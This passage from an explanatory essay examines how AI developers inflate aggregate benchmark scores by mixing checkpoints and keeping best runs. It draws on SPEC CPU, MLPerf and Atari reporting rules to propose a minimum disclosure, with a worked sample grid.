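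The EU's rules are more general. Developers can sign its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an appendix to the code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that the results carry over to real-world conditions. A composite that uses unreleased checkpoints has little external validity as a measure of what customers get.

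### How many results the tester chose from

A reader can estimate the sampling term from the noise in each score and the number of candidates. STREAM covers much of this by requiring developers to report the most relevant summary statistics (usually the mean, the maximum or both), a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs.

In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, a model averages 47.3% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points, and its best run scores 68.8%. If the runs differed only by luck, the best of ten would average about 60%, so something else probably helped. According to the example text, the best run used a slightly different prompt, so it belongs to another configuration and should have its own row.

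Disclosure doesn't remove the bias, however. In another of STREAM's examples, the developer generates five answers to each question, keeps the highest-scoring one, and then retries low-scoring questions up to three more times. If it keeps the best answer again, the extra attempts can raise the score but not lower it. A developer could follow this example, earn full credit and report a figure far above what the model achieves in one attempt. This is consistent with STREAM's purpose of grading the reporting rather than the test.

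Most public results don't come with enough information to repeat the test, let alone estimate the sampling term. Reuel and colleagues examined about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, at least one basic setting, such as the temperature or the prompt template, was missing. Where they could pair a developer's report with an outside evaluator's, the outside evaluators had reported these settings 16.6% of the time and the developers 0.0%.

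Choosing among published scores can also make a large difference. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. This affects few models for now, because only one organisation had reported results for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs.

The US standards agency NIST released AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary guidance, in January 2026. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST describes the draft as preliminary and asks for comments. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft's advice to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". Item-level results for every configuration would let outsiders apply the split-half correction.

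The Princeton researchers also want evaluators to report how much each task's results vary between runs, which would let readers estimate run-to-run noise directly. In their own study of 14 models, they ran each task five times.

The NIST draft attributes chance variation to the model's random choice of words and to the choice of test questions. A later NIST report, AI 800-3, used data from 22 AI models to show that generalised linear mixed models often measure uncertainty more precisely. These statistical models can treat test questions as a sample from a larger pool. Neither approach corrects the bias from choosing the highest score.

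The International Network's guide comes closest to preventing the sampling term. It tells evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final ones. It also tells them to choose settings using different questions from those used for the reported score. As a starting point, the guide suggests two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. These rules cover settings, but a developer could choose checkpoints the same way.

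Setting questions aside for tuning makes each score less precise. On a 200-question task where the model scores 60%, keeping only 50 questions for the final score doubles the standard error from 3.5 to 6.9 points. Averaging over ten tasks reduces the standard error to about 2.2 points, but it wouldn't reduce the bias from picking the best score on each task. The guide calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and a large benchmark can use a smaller share for tuning.

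### Base and peak results

None of these rules separates real specialisation from the other two terms, but a long-established practice in computer benchmarking comes close. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), an industry consortium, publishes SPEC CPU, a test of how fast a computer runs a set of programs. Speed depends partly on the compiler, which translates source code into processor instructions. Compiler settings that speed up one program can slow down another, so a manufacturer can get a higher score by choosing settings for each program separately.

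SPEC CPU 2017 has two kinds of result. For the base result, the manufacturer must use the same compiler settings for all programs in a suite that are written in the same language. For the peak result, it may choose different settings for each program. The manufacturer must report the base result but may omit the peak result, so a reader never sees a peak result alone.

A base result resembles a single-configuration score. Peak results differ from base results mostly because each program is compiled with its own settings, and customers can get the peak speed if they are willing to do the same. The closest equivalent in AI is choosing an effort level for each task.

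SPEC also limits selection among repeats. The tester runs each program two or three times and reports the slower of two results or the median of three. All the results on a page must come from one continuous run of SPEC's test software, so a manufacturer can't combine the fastest results from different runs. It could still repeat the whole run and submit the best one, but this gains less from luck than choosing the best result for each program. SPEC also reduces the version term by requiring that customers can buy the tested hardware and software within a few months of publication.

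Requiring one continuous run would be too strict for AI models, whose tests can validly be run weeks apart. The tester can get much of the same protection by declaring before each run whether it will count. The International Network's guide already recommends labelling logs by whether they come from a debugging, development or final run. If the tester adds the "final" label in advance and reports every run that has it, they can't later relabel a disappointing run as "debugging".

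### Repeats in MLPerf and on Atari games

MLPerf, a set of benchmarks for machine-learning hardware and software, shows how to combine repeated runs without favouring the best. Its training benchmarks measure how long a system takes to train a model to a fixed quality. This time varies with the random seed, which testers can't pick by hand. Under the original rules, testers ran image tasks five times and most others ten times, discarded the fastest and slowest runs, and averaged the rest. If errors are equally likely in both directions, this average isn't biased in the system's favour, unlike the best of several runs.

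MLPerf publishes no overall score, partly because users care about different tasks. This avoids the problem of composite scores in its official results, but anyone can still calculate one from the published table.

Researchers who train programs to play Atari games had a problem closer to that of AI developers, since they were choosing among saved versions of one program. Many reported the score of the best version found during training. In 2018, Machado and colleagues proposed a stricter protocol. Researchers would choose settings on a small group of training games, then use those settings for every game. They would report average performance at fixed points in training, such as after 200 million frames, and average the results over several runs.

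When researchers fix the reporting points in advance, they can't substitute a version that scored well by luck, and every game's score comes from the same stage of training. These programs still learned each game separately, so an average over games was never the score of one program that could play them all. For a language model, the natural reporting point is the released checkpoint.

In a 2021 study of Atari 100k, Agarwal and colleagues found that mixing averages with maximums had reversed a comparison. They also recommended better summary statistics, including the interquartile mean, which pools the runs from all tasks, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. They paired it with a bootstrap that resamples runs separately within each task. These methods reduce the influence of a few extreme results, but they work properly only if every run is included. If a tester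 enters only the best of five runs for each task, and those runs differ only by chance, the interquartile mean is still about 1.1 standard deviations too high.

### A minimum disclosure

A developer can expose all three terms by publishing five things with an aggregate score:

1. **The reference configuration.** Name the checkpoint and the elicitation settings, and say whether customers can use them.
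2. **Its single-configuration score.** Put this score first, with a measure of uncertainty.
3. **A label on any composite.** Print the composite next to the single-configuration score and say which configuration supplied each part.
4. **The grid.** Give every configuration's score on every task, with the test date and the benchmark version.
5. **The search.** State how many configurations and runs the developer tried, including any it discarded, and how it made the choice.

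The sample entry below uses the three-checkpoint grid from the beginning. In this example, each task has 100 problems, and the developer ran each checkpoint once on each task.

| Item | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Reference configuration | Checkpoint 3 (released), high effort, standard scaffold, one attempt per problem |
| Single-configuration score | 61.0 (standard error 2.8) |
| Composite peak score | 65.7, from checkpoint 1 on task A, checkpoint 3 on task B and checkpoint 2 on task C |
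| Search | Three checkpoints, one set of elicitation settings, nine runs, none discarded |
| Method of choice | Highest score on each task, chosen and reported on the same problems |

The grid with its invented dates would follow. The benchmark version is the same throughout.

| | Task A | Task B | Task C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1 | 70 (2 March) | 50 (2 March) | 60 (3 March) | 60 |
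| Checkpoint 2 | 66 (16 March) | 54 (16 March) | 69 (17 March) | 63 |
| Checkpoint 3 | 62 (6 April) | 58 (6 April) | 63 (7 April) | 61 |

A reader can now split the 4.7-point gap between the composite and the released model into roughly 2 points for the version term and 2.7 points for choosing a checkpoint for each task, though both parts include some luck.

Readers can also use the entry to check how much of the composite luck alone could explain. The nine scores average 61.3, each with a standard error of about 4.9 points. If all three checkpoints were equally good and their errors were independent, picking the highest score on each task would add 4.1 points on average, for a composite of 65.5. The actual composite is 65.7. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the expected composite would be about 64.3. The grid therefore contains little evidence that the checkpoints have different strengths,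 even though a different one scored highest on each task.

The number of candidates in this calculation has to include checkpoints that were tried but don't appear in the table. If the developer had tried ten checkpoints and published the results of three, luck could add as much as 7.5 points, not the 4.1 calculated from three.

The test dates also help readers identify scores that a temporary fault may have affected. The checkpoints were tested on different dates, so a server fault in early April would have affected only the released model. A reader who knew about the fault could ask for a retest, or for a score linked through a model tested on both dates.

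### Cost, secrecy and fixed settings

Testing the released checkpoint usually costs less than the search that produced the composite. In the sample entry, it accounts for three of the nine runs. A developer that could afford to test several snapshots on every task can normally afford to test one more.

Tests with human participants are harder to repeat. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is a request for comments on a draft about uplift studies, which measure how much AI improves people's performance on a task. Repeating one for each checkpoint would usually mean recruiting new participants. The developer can instead name the tested snapshot as the reference configuration, say that customers received a different version, and estimate the difference on a cheaper test, as STREAM suggests.

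An estimate of the difference between two versions' scores can be fairly rough. If both versions answer the same 100 problems, each score has a standard error of 4.9 points, and the errors have a correlation of 0.8, then the difference has a standard error of 3.1 points. A comparison this precise would reveal a large loss of ability but could easily miss a loss of 3 or 4 points. Using 400 problems would halve the standard error.

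A full grid might reveal sensitive information, such as which snapshot was best at a dangerous task or how a developer's training progressed. McCaslin and colleagues let developers leave hazardous details out of a public report if they give those details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body. The same arrangement could work for the grid. The institute would check the arithmetic and the number of candidates, and the developer would publish the reference score, the labelled composite and the size of the search. Neutral names such as "checkpoint A" would hide most of the training history.

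Fixed settings can understate a model's capability, but the disclosure doesn't require every developer to use the same ones. Under the International Network's guide, evaluators should always mark answers in a comparable way, but they may adapt prompts and other settings to the model to find out what it can do. A developer can therefore tune its reference configuration on separate problems and report the resulting reference score. It can also print a peak score alongside, as computer manufacturers do, to show what further tuning achieves on each task. In a safety assessment, it may base its decision on the highest score and still print the reference score.

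Developers may not be willing to fill in another form. Reuel and colleagues note that few evaluators have adopted earlier documentation schemes that required manual completion. For the median benchmark in their database, they found only 10.7% of the information they looked for. Testing software could produce most of the minimum disclosure automatically, because its logs can already contain the model version, settings, date and score of every run. Someone would still have to explain how the developer made its choice, and an outsider would need the complete logs to confirm that no runs were missing.
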